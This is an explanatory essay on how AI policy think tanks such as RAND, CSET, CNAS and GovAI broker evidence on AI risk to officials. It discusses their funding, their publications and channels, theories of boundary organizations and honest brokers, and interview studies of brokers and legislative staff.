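# Think tanks and boundary organizations as brokers of evidence on AI risk

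## What AI policy research organizations do

AI policy research organizations study how artificial intelligence affects security, the economy and public life, and advise the people who write laws, budgets and rules. The best known in the United States are RAND, a large nonprofit research contractor; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown University; and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security institute in Washington. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does similar work in Britain. Much of their AI work concerns AI risk, the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. People may misuse the systems, such as by breaking into computer networks or designing a biological weapon. The systems may also act against their makers' intentions, or change work and warfare faster than governments can adjust.

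### Why officials rely on intermediaries

Few officials read the research on AI risk themselves. Whether a test shows that a model can help an attacker depends on details, such as how many attempts the testers allowed and whether they switched off the model's safeguards. A congressional aide with six other subjects to cover has no time to check these. Findings also go stale quickly. According to its annual report for 2025, CSET's cybersecurity team helped policymakers interpret that year's release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the first reported hacking campaign orchestrated by AI, in which Chinese hackers used tools from the American AI company Anthropic (CSET, 2026).

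AI developers see how their unreleased systems behave and choose what to publish, so everyone else has only part of the evidence. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (work on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), agreed and gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent. *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), which Daniel Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opens with this episode and argues against slowing AI down. An official who reads both sides cannot check Hubinger's estimate and is not much better able to check Castro's reply.

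Some subjects have not reached officials at all. In 2025, according to CSET, the use of AI to automate AI research was a growing concern among insiders but "largely absent from policy conversations". That summer, CSET held a closed-door workshop with experts who disagreed strongly. Its staff then provided the main service an intermediary offers, identifying where the experts actually agreed, where their disagreements were real, and what data would help settle the rest.

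The organizations themselves tend to say they exist because government lacks the capacity to gather evidence for itself. In *Understanding organisations that provide evidence for policy*, MacKillop and Downe studied three bodies that bring research to governments: the Wales Centre for Public Policy, the Mowat Centre in Canada and the Africa Centre for Evidence. All three gave much the same explanation. It is plausible, but it is also what such bodies would be expected to say, and both researchers work at the Welsh centre.

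### Think tanks, brokers and their neighbors

A think tank is an organization outside government that produces research and recommendations meant for policymakers. A knowledge broker is a person or organization that carries research findings to decision-makers and decision-makers' questions to researchers. "Think tank" names a kind of institution and "knowledge broker" names a job, so one body can be both, and a single well-connected analyst can be a broker without any institution to speak of. (Scholars also use "boundary organization", for a body that works between science and politics and answers to both.)

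The distinction between the two terms is blurry in practice. According to MacKillop and Downe, organizations that specialize in brokering put evidence at the center of their work, hire people who have worked in both research and policy, and are close to government, which often funds them. That closeness can leave them vulnerable to political change. A newly elected government abolished the Mowat Centre during MacKillop and Downe's fieldwork.

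A university policy center does a think tank's work from inside a university, which is its legal parent and sets its employment rules. Some centers mainly bring people together. Perry World House, at the University of Pennsylvania, runs workshops, invites visiting experts and hosts work by others, such as RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). CSET, by contrast, has its own research teams and data.

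Lobby groups differ from think tanks, at least in law. A lobbyist represents the interests of a client or a membership and asks officials for particular decisions, and American law requires many lobbyists to register. Most US think tanks are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which limits how much lobbying they may do. CNAS states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it does not lobby and will not represent anyone's interests. Lobbying registers are not always easy to interpret. One U.S. Senate lobbying-disclosure record names RAND as a client but lists no lobbying activities, so the record by itself is not evidence that anybody lobbied. An organization that does not lobby can still have a point of view, as the title of Castro's article shows.

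Model evaluators test AI systems directly, for example to find out whether a model can give useful help with a biological weapon. Think tanks normally consider what governments should do about such results, but RAND now does both. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* reproduces a funder's note on a 2025 gift for Canary, a RAND project that develops evaluation methods, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and shares the findings to inform policy.

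Government advisory bodies, unlike think tanks, have an official mandate to give advice. Congress sets some of them up for a single subject, as it did with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The National Academies, chartered by Congress, convene panels of scientists. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists their reports on AI and the future of work and on AI in biotechnology, and a rapid expert consultation on cybersecurity. Think tanks also provide evidence to these bodies. CSET, for example, briefed the biotechnology commission and says its findings informed the final recommendations.

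It can be just as hard to separate policy research from industry. In December 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group, published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the final report of a joint task force with NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. The report proposes ways to support workers through disruption that NVIDIA's products would help to cause. Both organizations' logos appear at the top, so readers can see that the report is a joint one.

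### Four organizations

RAND is the oldest and by far the largest of the four. It began in 1946 as a project for the U.S. Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948, with the Air Force as its only client at first. RAND's *How We're Funded* now lists more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, but according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*, federal agencies supplied 92 percent of its US contract and grant revenue in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Total revenue and support that year came to $555.7 million. RAND runs four federally funded research and development centers, which are independent bodies that do studies for the US government, and some of that work is classified. Its staff has shrunk from 2,296 people in 2022, according to a tax filing on ProPublica's website, to an estimated 2,087 in June 2026, according to Revelio Labs' *How many employees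 does The RAND have?* (2026). Casuso (2025), in *RAND Lays Off Local Workers*, reported 192 layoffs during that period.

RAND says that clients and grantmakers largely choose its topics, and that it uses gifts and its endowment for questions "too new or too urgent" to attract a client. Some of its AI work is of this second kind. RAND funds its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI from operating income and gifts. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) So on this subject RAND often studies questions that its own staff and donors chose, before any official has asked them. In RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if employers and governments assume that permanent automation is imminent. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI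 Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn a polarized argument into concrete strategies. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* covers the economics of controlling access to AI.

RAND states that it does not advocate specific policies, but on another page it promises leaders "sharp recommendations". These statements are consistent only if advocacy means promoting a recommendation after an analysis has reached it. Many people who work in policy would accept that distinction, though many recipients of the recommendations would not notice it.

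CSET was founded in 2019 and is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Unlike RAND, which has clients, it relies on donors, and it announced early on that its main funder had raised its total commitment to more than $100 million. It calls itself the largest research organization in the world working on AI policy, though whether that is true depends on how many of RAND's two thousand staff one counts. It specializes in data, much of it from Chinese sources. For a 2025 report, its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards to identify the Chinese companies that supply the People's Liberation Army, and the *Wall Street Journal* ran the findings as an exclusive. Other work in 2025 covered biotechnology, cybersecurity, chip supply chains and the AI workforce. Some of CSET's work is not about danger from AI. *Outpaced*, from August 2026, blames slow security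 approvals for keeping good software from American troops.

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. It is a 501(c)(3) charity with 45 to 50 full-time staff and had a budget of $13.6 million in fiscal 2023, about a fortieth of RAND's revenue two years later. Its Technology and National Security program, one of seven, does most of its AI work. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views in a publication are its authors' alone. Donors must accept that CNAS has full control over content, and it publishes their names. As a small institute, it relies heavily on its people's connections. Its founders, board members and staff have held senior posts in the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House, or gone on to them, so a CNAS analyst may be briefing a former colleague. Companies can join a partnership program that gives them access to the center's experts and a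 part in selected research projects.

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, out of earlier groups at Oxford and Yale. He then took a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and GovAI said that Oxford would not allow a dual appointment. GovAI became an independent nonprofit in 2021. It focuses on the threat that general-purpose AI may pose to security. Its researchers study how developers should decide what to release, what regulators can do, what countries could agree on, and how control over computing power affects the outcome. The field is small, and some people have roles at more than one organization. GovAI lists Lennart Heim, who also works at RAND, as an adjunct fellow, and its affiliates include staff of two other British organizations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Tony Blair Institute.

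A few philanthropies fund much of this work, above all Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. People disagree about whether organizations that depend on such funding can be neutral.

### Products and channels

The basic product is the research report, which sets out evidence and method in enough detail for other specialists to check. Officials rarely read a full report, but it supports the organization's shorter publications. Policy briefs give the finding and the options in a few pages, while commentaries and op-eds present one argument to a wide readership when a subject is in the news. CSET also publishes translations, a newsletter and public data tools. Its Supply Chain Explorer, for example, shows where China has progressed in making its own semiconductors and where the United States still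 has a large lead. Officials can return to such a tool with new questions, which they can't do with a report.

Private briefings let officials ask questions they would not ask in public. These briefings are nearly invisible to outsiders, and counts of publications or citations do not include them. Workshops and conferences bring together people who would not otherwise meet. The annual CNAS conference draws more than 800 people.

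Congressional testimony puts a researcher's views on the public record. A committee invites a witness, who submits a written statement, speaks for a few minutes and takes questions. In 2025 Helen Toner of CSET testified about trade secrets in AI development to a House Judiciary subcommittee, and her colleague William Hannas testified about Chinese technology transfer to a Senate committee. Witnesses may be invited for their expertise or because someone on the committee expects them to agree.

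AI policy research organizations submit formal comments to government agencies. When a US agency proposes a rule, it must generally publish the draft, accept comments and answer the significant ones. Agencies also request information at an earlier stage. CSET, for example, formally responded to the Trump administration's request for information on high-skilled immigration. The Center for Data Innovation files enough of these submissions to give them their own category on its website.

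In a policy game, or tabletop exercise, participants decide how to respond to an invented crisis. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) draws together 26 of them, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, the players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than safety nets could cope. The designers wrote AGI into the scenarios, so these warnings are evidence of what the players thought, not that AGI will arrive or have those effects. The games are useful because they show officials which powers, plans and contacts they would lack in a real crisis.

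Some of these organizations run fellowships to develop people. Each year CNAS picks 20 to 25 people aged 27 to 35 for a part-time program of dinners, private meetings and a study trip, which gives them a network early in their careers. GovAI uses fellowships to train new researchers. Its alumni have gone on to work in government, at CSET and RAND, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which make the kind of products the fellows were learning to govern.

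In a secondment, someone from a think tank or university takes a temporary post in a government office, works under its managers, and then goes back. In the US, secondments often run under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, other levels of government and some nonprofits. The home employer can keep the person on its payroll while the agency repays all, some or none of the cost. The agency gets expertise that it could not hire quickly, and the home employer gets back someone who knows how the office makes decisions. Secondments also put someone with an outside employer among the officials who draft policy.

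Public records show little about secondments. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 398739* (2026), a copy of RAND's federal audit data, lists $1.88 million for the "mobility" of employees between governments, out of $323 million that RAND spent from federal awards in fiscal 2025. The entry carries the Defense Department's program prefix. If a seconded researcher costs $200,000 a year, the money would cover about nine people, but the entry doesn't show whether any of them worked on AI.

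## Theories of how brokers connect research and policy

Whether a secondment is a conflict of interest or a sensible arrangement depends on how science and politics should interact. Most theory on that question comes from sociologists and political scientists who studied Victorian lecturers, farm advisers and climate panels, and parts of it don't apply well to AI think tanks.

### Boundary work and boundary organizations

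Philosophers have long tried to say what distinguishes science from non-science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead asked how scientists persuade others where that boundary lies. Boundary work means publicly presenting selected features of science so that a rival activity falls outside science.

John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured to the public in Victorian London, wanted more money and authority for scientists. The clergy were an obstacle, so he told audiences that science, unlike religion, was useful and rested on observed facts. Engineers were also an obstacle because they got the credit for steam engines and telegraphs, so he described science to audiences as theoretical and pure, as much a part of culture as Homer's *Iliad*. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science is both practical and pure.

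A case from 1982 is closer to AI policy. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and the Pentagon blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optical engineering meeting. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that university research was basic knowledge, accounted for very little of the leakage, and should stay free of controls. It also told legislators that America's technological lead depended on this research, and hinted that the research needed more money. The panel distinguished sharply between basic and applied science when it wanted to keep the government out, but blurred the distinction when it wanted funds.

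RAND does something similar when it disclaims advocacy and promises recommendations. Gieryn's idea explains why an organization would want both descriptions, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether RAND has drawn the line between analysis and advocacy in the right place.

If the line between science and politics moves whenever that suits somebody, politicians may bend science to their ends, or experts may take over decisions that belong to elected people. To prevent this, the political scientist David Guston proposed an organization that straddles the line and lets both sides argue about it within the organization. He formulated the idea in a 1999 study of technology transfer. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, gave three criteria for such organizations, and Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations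 in Environmental Policy and Science*, introduced the idea to environmental researchers.

A boundary organization must give people the opportunity, and sometimes a reason, to make things that both scientists and politicians can use, which sociologists call boundary objects. A patent is one, because a scientist can use it to prove who made a discovery first and a politician can count it as a sign that research is productive. The organization must do the same for "standardized packages", which change how both groups work, such as a model contract for joint research between government scientists and companies.

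People from both science and politics must take part, usually with professionals who mediate between them.

A boundary organization must also answer separately to researchers and policymakers. Guston took this idea from principal-agent theory, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent but cannot see everything the agent knows or does, and so relies on incentives and monitoring. The organization has principals in both groups and survives by satisfying both.

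County farm advisers on the High Plains can't ignore farmers or scientists for long. An elected local committee helps each adviser set priorities and can recommend firing the adviser. The adviser's employer is the state agricultural college, whose scientists supply much of the research.

Guston's example from Washington is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board and used its work, so the OTA negotiated their differences within each study and produced reports that either party could use. It stayed neutral in order to survive, but a new Republican Congress abolished it in 1995, mainly as a gesture toward cutting spending.

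Guston and colleagues described their workshop as a "plausibility probe". They looked for organizations that fit the criteria and found some, but did not test whether these organizations were better than others at getting knowledge to officials. The case study of farm advisers went further than most, with more than 80 interviews and a survey of 220 county agents, but it concerned an aquifer under Nebraska, and its findings may not apply to AI.

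### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Guston's criteria describe an organization, but many officials would rather know whether to trust and use a particular piece of evidence. Cash, Clark and colleagues offer a test for that in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002). Evidence is credible if people believe it meets scientific standards, salient if it bears on a decision they face, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and considered their concerns. A journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, appeared in 2003.

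In each case, the audience makes the judgment. A state water plan can look authoritative to officials in the capital but ignorant to a farmer who knows the local wells. People who can't assess the science themselves judge its credibility by the process, who was involved and the organization's record. Most officials reading about AI risk are in this position.

Cash and colleagues argue that evidence must meet a minimum standard of credibility, salience (relevance to decision-makers) and legitimacy at the same time. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific exercise meant for them, because they had little interest in the questions it answered. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, took great care over credibility, but developing countries still questioned its early work because few of their scientists had taken part.

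Improving one quality can damage another. Suppose a think tank has drafted a report on the theft of AI model weights, the numbers a system learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The draft estimates how likely foreign spies are to steal weights from American developers and recommends security standards. It is sound but rather general, and a Senate committee is about to write a bill.

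To make the report timely, its writers ask the committee's staff what they need, cut the text to six pages and finish in two weeks. The new version answers the staff's question, which is whether one standard should apply to every developer or only to those with the largest models. But there is no time for outside review, so an estimate based on two interviews stays in, and a security engineer who reads it sees that little evidence supports it. A senator who opposes the bill can point out that the people drafting it also chose the report's question, and developers whom nobody consulted in those two weeks can fairly complain about the process.

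Now suppose the team spends nine months making the six-page version more rigorous. They drop every incident they can't confirm, pay engineers to attempt authorized break-ins and send the draft to outside reviewers. The single estimate becomes a wide range with a page of conditions. Because developers hold most of the evidence and share it only under confidentiality agreements, only a few people with the right contacts can take part. The resulting evidence is much better, but it comes out after the bill has passed, and the group that produced it left out almost everyone who doubts that model weights need to be secured.

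A more inclusive version of the report involves start-ups, cloud companies, academics, civil liberties groups and officials from allied countries. Some of these people publish model weights on purpose and want to discuss whether secrecy is desirable at all, so the report gains a long chapter on that question. Committee staff then have to search for what a standard should require. Interested parties also negotiate the wording of the theft estimate, which makes specialists trust it less.

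Some of these changes would make the report both fairer and more credible. For example, a cloud engineer at the meeting might notice that the report had the wrong route for a theft. Something similar could have helped off Newfoundland before the cod stocks collapsed. Scientists there used catch data from the offshore fleet and had no way to include what inshore fishermen were seeing. The inshore fishermen called the process unfair, and they were right that there were fewer fish.

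Involving outside groups only at certain stages may reduce the drawbacks. The U.S. National Assessment of Climate Change began with regional groups that helped set the agenda, then handed the analysis to a narrower set of experts. The think tank could let committee staff and critics shape its questions for a month, then keep both away from the findings. Cash and colleagues call this a selectively permeable boundary and assign a mediator to manage it.

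The trade-offs are plausible and the cases behind them are detailed, but the thresholds are a weak point because nobody can say beforehand how much legitimacy is enough. Once officials have ignored a report, it is always possible to find something it lacked. Cash and colleagues concede that they have no formula for the balance. The test is more useful as a checklist for authors than for predicting which reports will matter.

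### Four roles for experts

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke considers how individual experts should behave and restates four roles from his 2007 book, *The Honest Broker*. For example, a legislative committee might be considering a bill on the theft of AI model weights. A pure scientist publishes a paper on how thieves might extract weights and has no dealings with the committee. A science arbiter answers the committee's factual questions, such as whether a kind of encryption would have stopped a known attack, but does not comment on the bill. An issue advocate uses the evidence to argue for or against the bill. An honest broker sets out the options, which might include mandatory standards, legal liability, government help with security or no action, explains the likely consequences of each, and leaves the choice to the committee.

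An honest broker is defined by "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice", according to a passage reproduced in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*. Pielke (2015) gives the example of travel websites such as Expedia, which list flights and let the traveler pick one.

Pielke's roles come from a two-by-two grid. One axis is about science: either facts come first and policy follows, or the users of research help to shape it. The other is about democracy, and according to a review in American Scientist, Pielke names its two views after James Madison and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. On the first view, politics is a contest of interests in which scientists are one more group of advocates. On the second, the public can choose well only if somebody sets out the alternatives, so experts serve democracy by clarifying them.

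Pielke accepts advocacy but objects to stealth advocacy, in which an expert pushes a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, he has accused the IPCC of this. He also thinks some debates do not need an honest broker. If advocacy groups together cover the available choices, officials can listen to all of them.

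Gluckman, Bardsley and Kaiser (2021), in *Brokerage at the science–policy interface*, complain that Pielke never explained how to do a broker's job, which they divide into evidence synthesis and brokerage. Evidence synthesis brings together what several disciplines know, along with the gaps and uncertainties. Brokerage takes the result to officials and finds out what they need to know, which may differ from what they asked. For example, the New Zealand government once asked whether its standards for methamphetamine contamination in houses were appropriate, and the advisers concluded that the real question was whether the houses needed testing at all.

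In this account, a broker makes sure that the synthesis is sound and that officials understand its implications. The broker offers choices instead of a recommendation where appropriate, admits any remaining bias, and takes no part in the decision. The broker also includes minority scientific views if there is acceptable evidence for them. Advice helps most while officials are still framing a problem. Once a party has announced its policy, it mostly wants support.

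Gluckman and colleagues conclude that brokers need a formal position with early and repeated access to government. The ideal broker in their article looks much like Peter Gluckman himself when he was chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister. Few think tanks are entitled to such access, so they try to get it through private briefings, secondments and former colleagues in office.

### Hybrids and expert communities

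In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), the sociologist Thomas Medvetz places think tanks in a space between academia, politics, business and the media, and doubts that they belong to the research world. A successful think tank gathers something from each field, such as scholarly credentials, access to officials, donors' money and press attention, while avoiding the appearance of being controlled by any one of them. Its analysts need to be scholarly enough to be believed, political enough to be useful, good at raising money and able to give journalists a quotation quickly.

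Guston argues that working between research and politics keeps an organization honest because both sides can hold it to account. Medvetz suggests that this position may instead let a think tank escape full accountability to either side, because it can tell academics that it is too practical for their standards and tell politicians that it is too scholarly to be a lobbyist. He also worries that think tanks crowd out scholars who are more independent but less convenient.

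Another line of work focuses on networks of experts, who may work for many different employers. In 1992, the political scientist Peter Haas popularized the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognized experts who share principles, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. One such community, of nuclear strategists, helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

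Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI researchers, engineers and campaigners. Between 2013 and 2019 they helped to put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter about them. Belfield took from earlier scholarship five conditions under which such communities persuade governments:

- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
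- The experts have access to decision-makers.
- The subject suits technical evidence, and the experts' aims are compatible with those of existing institutions.
- The experts get involved early or in a technical phase.
- They are more united and credible than their opponents.

Belfield judged that the AI community met all five criteria fairly well, but expected its opportunity for influence to shrink as positions hardened and the subject became more partisan. He was part of that community himself, working at a Cambridge center on existential risk and holding a fellowship at one of the new AI centers he listed as achievements. The disagreement at CSET's 2025 workshop suggests he was right to be cautious about the community's unity.

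Unity makes an epistemic community persuasive, but Gluckman and colleagues want a broker to pass on dissent. If analysts at several think tanks trained together, share a view of AI risk and want the same policy, an official who consults all of them may hear one opinion several times and mistake it for independent confirmation.

### How RAND, CSET and CNAS fit the definitions

All three organizations make things that both researchers and officials can use. An official can consult CSET's Supply Chain Explorer when planning controls on chips, and an economist can use it as data. Strategists and civil servants can both use RAND's policy games. Researchers and officials also take part in the organizations' work through games, workshops, secondments and careers that move between research and government.

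Accountability to both sides is harder to find. RAND comes nearest on the political side, because the federal agencies that provide most of its revenue can decline to renew a contract. On the scientific side, the main checks on it are its own reviewers and its reputation, and no scientific body could shut it down. CSET is nearly the opposite. Belonging to Georgetown ties it to the research world, but officials have no formal power over it and can only stop reading its work. CNAS answers to its board and its donors. Donors don't fit Guston's scheme, since they belong to neither government nor science.

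In *Making sense of knowledge-brokering organisations* (2023), MacKillop, Connell and colleagues suggest two labels for brokers besides "boundary organization". A policy entrepreneur invests time, money or reputation in promoting a project, and looks for the moment when a recognized problem, a ready solution and favorable politics coincide. A problem broker persuades officials that something is a problem but leaves the solution open. From interviews with staff of brokering organizations, they concluded that one organization can be all three at once.

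In these terms, RAND's federally sponsored research centers are close to being boundary organizations. Its gift-funded work on AGI, which addresses questions officials have not yet asked, is closer to problem brokering. CSET was a problem broker when it took up the automation of AI research, and it becomes a policy entrepreneur when it recommends a remedy. CNAS fits "policy entrepreneur" best of the three, since its analysts argue for particular policies and its connections in government help it act when an opportunity arises.

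Guston argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was neutral because either party could punish it for bias. A think tank that doesn't answer to two opposing parties lacks that constraint, so if it is neutral, there must be another reason, perhaps the habits of its staff or the variety of its donors.

### Neutrality, independence and transparency

Neutrality, independence and transparency are different properties. A neutral organization has no preferred outcome. No funder or client controls the questions, findings or publications of an independent one. A transparent one shows outsiders who pays for its work, how it reached its findings and what advice it gave. Think tanks often answer a charge of bias by saying that they are independent or that they publish their donors' names, but an organization can do both and still prefer a particular outcome.

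The Health Effects Institute is hard to judge on neutrality and independence. It dates from the late 1970s, when the Environmental Protection Agency and American carmakers did not trust each other's research on exhaust fumes. Each side agreed to pay half the cost, about $3 million a year. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired the board. The sponsors approve appointments to the board, which then runs the institute without them, and a separate committee publishes a critique alongside each study. But the institute begins each round of research by asking its sponsors what they need to know, so it is not fully independent, at least in choosing its questions. Its claim to neutrality is still strong, because its two sponsors feared opposite errors and each would complain about results biased toward the other. By contrast, a retired engineer who lives on savings and campaigns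 for a halt to AI development is fully independent but not neutral.

The arrangement had a drawback, as one would expect from Cash's test. A 1993 National Academy review found the institute's research to be of high quality but short on relevance and timeliness. The reviewers advised it to find sponsors outside the car industry and worry less about balanced funding. This would have made it less dependent on any one sponsor, but might also have weakened the balance that kept it neutral.

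The joint report on AI and workers by SCSP and NVIDIA shows that a broker can be transparent without making its neutrality easy to judge. The report discloses NVIDIA's part in it, but that disclosure doesn't show which proposals the task force considered and dropped. Readers who know about NVIDIA's involvement can look for a slant, but an official with an hour to spare probably won't find it.

Independence and transparency can conflict. Gluckman and colleagues accept that openness works for formal reports but hardly at all for informal advice, because officials stop asking early questions if those questions leak. An analyst may find it easier to tell an official in private that a policy favored by the analyst's largest donor won't work. But the same confidentiality would cover an analyst who used the meeting to promote the donor's policy, and nobody outside the room could tell the difference.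 RAND's classified studies raise a similar difficulty, since the public can't inspect them.

### The objection that no broker is neutral

Many scholars think Pielke's honest broker is impossible even in principle, because somebody has to decide which options go on the list. A broker who offers Congress licensing, liability and voluntary standards for AI has left out a ban on training larger models, and perhaps the option of doing nothing. Pielke's example of Expedia is more awkward than he seems to have intended, because a travel site earns commission on bookings and decides the order in which flights appear.

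Value judgments also come in before a broker lists policy options. Gluckman and colleagues say that values affect which questions researchers study, how they study them, and how far their conclusions go beyond their findings. Suppose testers find that an AI model slightly improved novices' work with dangerous microbes, by an amount that could be due to chance. Whether to report a danger depends partly on whether a false alarm that delays a useful product seems worse than a missed warning. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the result but not eliminate it. MacKillop and colleagues add that brokers help decide what counts as evidence, and say the "honest broker" label is often unrealistic.

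Pielke grants much of this. His roles are ideal types, and he says that individuals find it very hard to be honest brokers in a political fight, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He recommends giving the job to a group instead. A summary of his roles on naturalsciences.ch, a Swiss Academy of Sciences website, describes stakeholders with a range of views, experience and knowledge working together. Others in the group can then see each member's blind spots. Gluckman and colleagues take a similar view. They treat freedom from bias as an ideal that brokers should pursue but never fully reach, and they prefer an accountable individual supported by a diverse process.

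This answers the objection only to the extent that the group is mixed. Ten AI policy analysts who share funders, fellowships and former employers may all leave out the same option without noticing. A panel that included an open-weight developer, a trade unionist and someone who wants AI development to stop would do better, though it would be slower and its report harder to write. Pielke's standard is still easier to apply than a test of whether experts are neutral, because anyone can read a list of options and check whether it includes and fairly describes the ones the experts are known to dislike.

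## What interviews and field studies say about effective brokers

In interviews, brokers talk about which officials they know, how fast they can answer a question, and how hard it is to find staff who understand both research and politics. They seldom describe their work in the terms that theorists use.

Much of this interview work comes from Cardiff University. MacKillop and Downe studied organizations in Wales, Ontario and South Africa. They interviewed ten senior staff in 2019 and three outside experts over the next two years, and read the organizations' documents and press coverage. For *Leading research–policy engagement*, Martin (2025) interviewed the heads of 12 British organizations in the spring of 2024. Eight ran members of the What Works network, a group of centers that collect evidence on public services such as schools and policing, and in some cases pay for trials to produce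 it. Martin had led work of this kind and asked only a few open questions, so the interviews were more like conversations between colleagues and probably produced franker stories than those on the organizations' websites. But because Martin and the interviewees had all worked as brokers, the interviews lack an outside view of what makes a broker effective.

### What brokers say works

Most of Martin's interviewees thought dealing with policymakers was the most important thing they did, and they spent much of that time listening. A broker who listens learns what an office is trying to decide, when it must decide, and what form of evidence it could use. One leader hoped officials would come to see the broker as "just like part of the furniture".

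Brokerage is hard to fund. The same leader said that everyone likes the idea but "no one wants to pay for it", because the early months of building relationships look like nothing to a funder. AI think tanks presumably have the same problem, since they can show donors their reports but not the phone calls that may have mattered more.

Brokers also stressed timing. A staff member at the Africa Centre for Evidence in Johannesburg told MacKillop and Downe that a beautiful systematic review is not rigorous if it arrives an hour after the committee has met. Few academics would define rigor that way. Martin found the same disagreement inside the British organizations, where staff who reviewed the evidence wanted more rigor and staff who dealt with officials wanted something relevant by the deadline. Directors spent time mediating between the two groups, so managing the trade-off Cash described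 between credibility and salience can be part of a director's job.

Timing can also depend on luck. One team spent months assembling evidence that led directly to draft legislation, but the draft never became law after a new secretary of state took over.

Experience in both research and government came up repeatedly, mostly because few people had it. Half of Martin's 12 leaders had doctorates, and most had worked early in their careers in charities, think tanks, professional bodies or local government. None arrived with all the skills the job needed. Academics had to learn how to deal with officials, people from policy jobs had to earn researchers' respect, and one leader called candidates who could do both "unicorns".

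People with mixed backgrounds don't necessarily have an easy time. Medvetz suspected that think tanks use their position between fields to escape the standards of each. One of Martin's interviewees felt like a "shock absorber", not academic enough for academics or policy-oriented enough for policymakers. Another found that not being an academic made it easier to act as an honest broker between rival schools of research method.

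Martin was struck that leaders of such different organizations gave such similar accounts, and concluded that the job has a common core. That may be right, but eight of the 12 leaders belonged to one network, and people who attend the same meetings can pick up the same way of describing their work.

### Closeness and independence

The staff MacKillop and Downe interviewed insisted that a broker could be both close to government and independent of it. They pointed to their right to publish, their use of peer review, and the times they had refused or reworded a question. One interviewee at the Mowat Centre in Ontario said the government trusted the center because it knew the staff were not trying to embarrass it, not because they produced evidence it liked. Brokers also argued that evidence is of little use to the government that pays for it unless other people see the supplier as independent.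 This is a good argument because it gives the funder a reason not to interfere.

Other remarks in the same interviews suggest the opposite. The Mowat Centre avoided provincial issues that were "currently heavily contested", and one of its staff mentioned keeping in mind the chances that the funder would renew the grant. A staff member at the center in Wales wondered whether it was giving ministers answers they already expected. These pressures affect which questions get asked without requiring anyone to change a finding, so checking every published report for errors would not reveal them.

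One of the Mowat Centre's successes shows how differently a broker and an outsider can see the broker's role. The Ontario government used the center's work to contest a federal tax change, and a staff member said the work succeeded because the center had "depoliticised" the issue and explained it. But the center's stated aims included a better fiscal deal for Ontario, so to the federal government the work must have looked like advocacy for one side in a dispute about money.

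Liberal governments had funded the center from the start, and a new government abolished it even though it had avoided controversy. The Office of Technology Assessment kept both parties on its board, and Congress closed it anyway. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that neither closeness to one side nor balance between the two reliably protects a broker that depends on public money. CSET and GovAI rely on philanthropic funding, which removes this danger but makes them dependent on donors instead.

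### What congressional staff say

Interviews with officials are more useful here than interviews with brokers, who can only guess how officials see them. The most relevant work is Kirshenbaum's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*. Kirshenbaum, a fisheries biologist who became a Senate aide, interviewed 26 current and former senior staff by video between March and September 2022, 15 from Democratic offices and 11 from Republican ones. Kirshenbaum asked them, among other things, where they would look for information on climate change, genetically modified organisms, and PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

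Kirshenbaum then ranked ten sources by how often and how favorably the staff mentioned them. Party leadership came first, followed by committee staff, the internet, constituents, colleagues, government resources such as the Congressional Research Service, industry lobbyists, academic scientists, think tanks and, last, other nongovernmental organizations.

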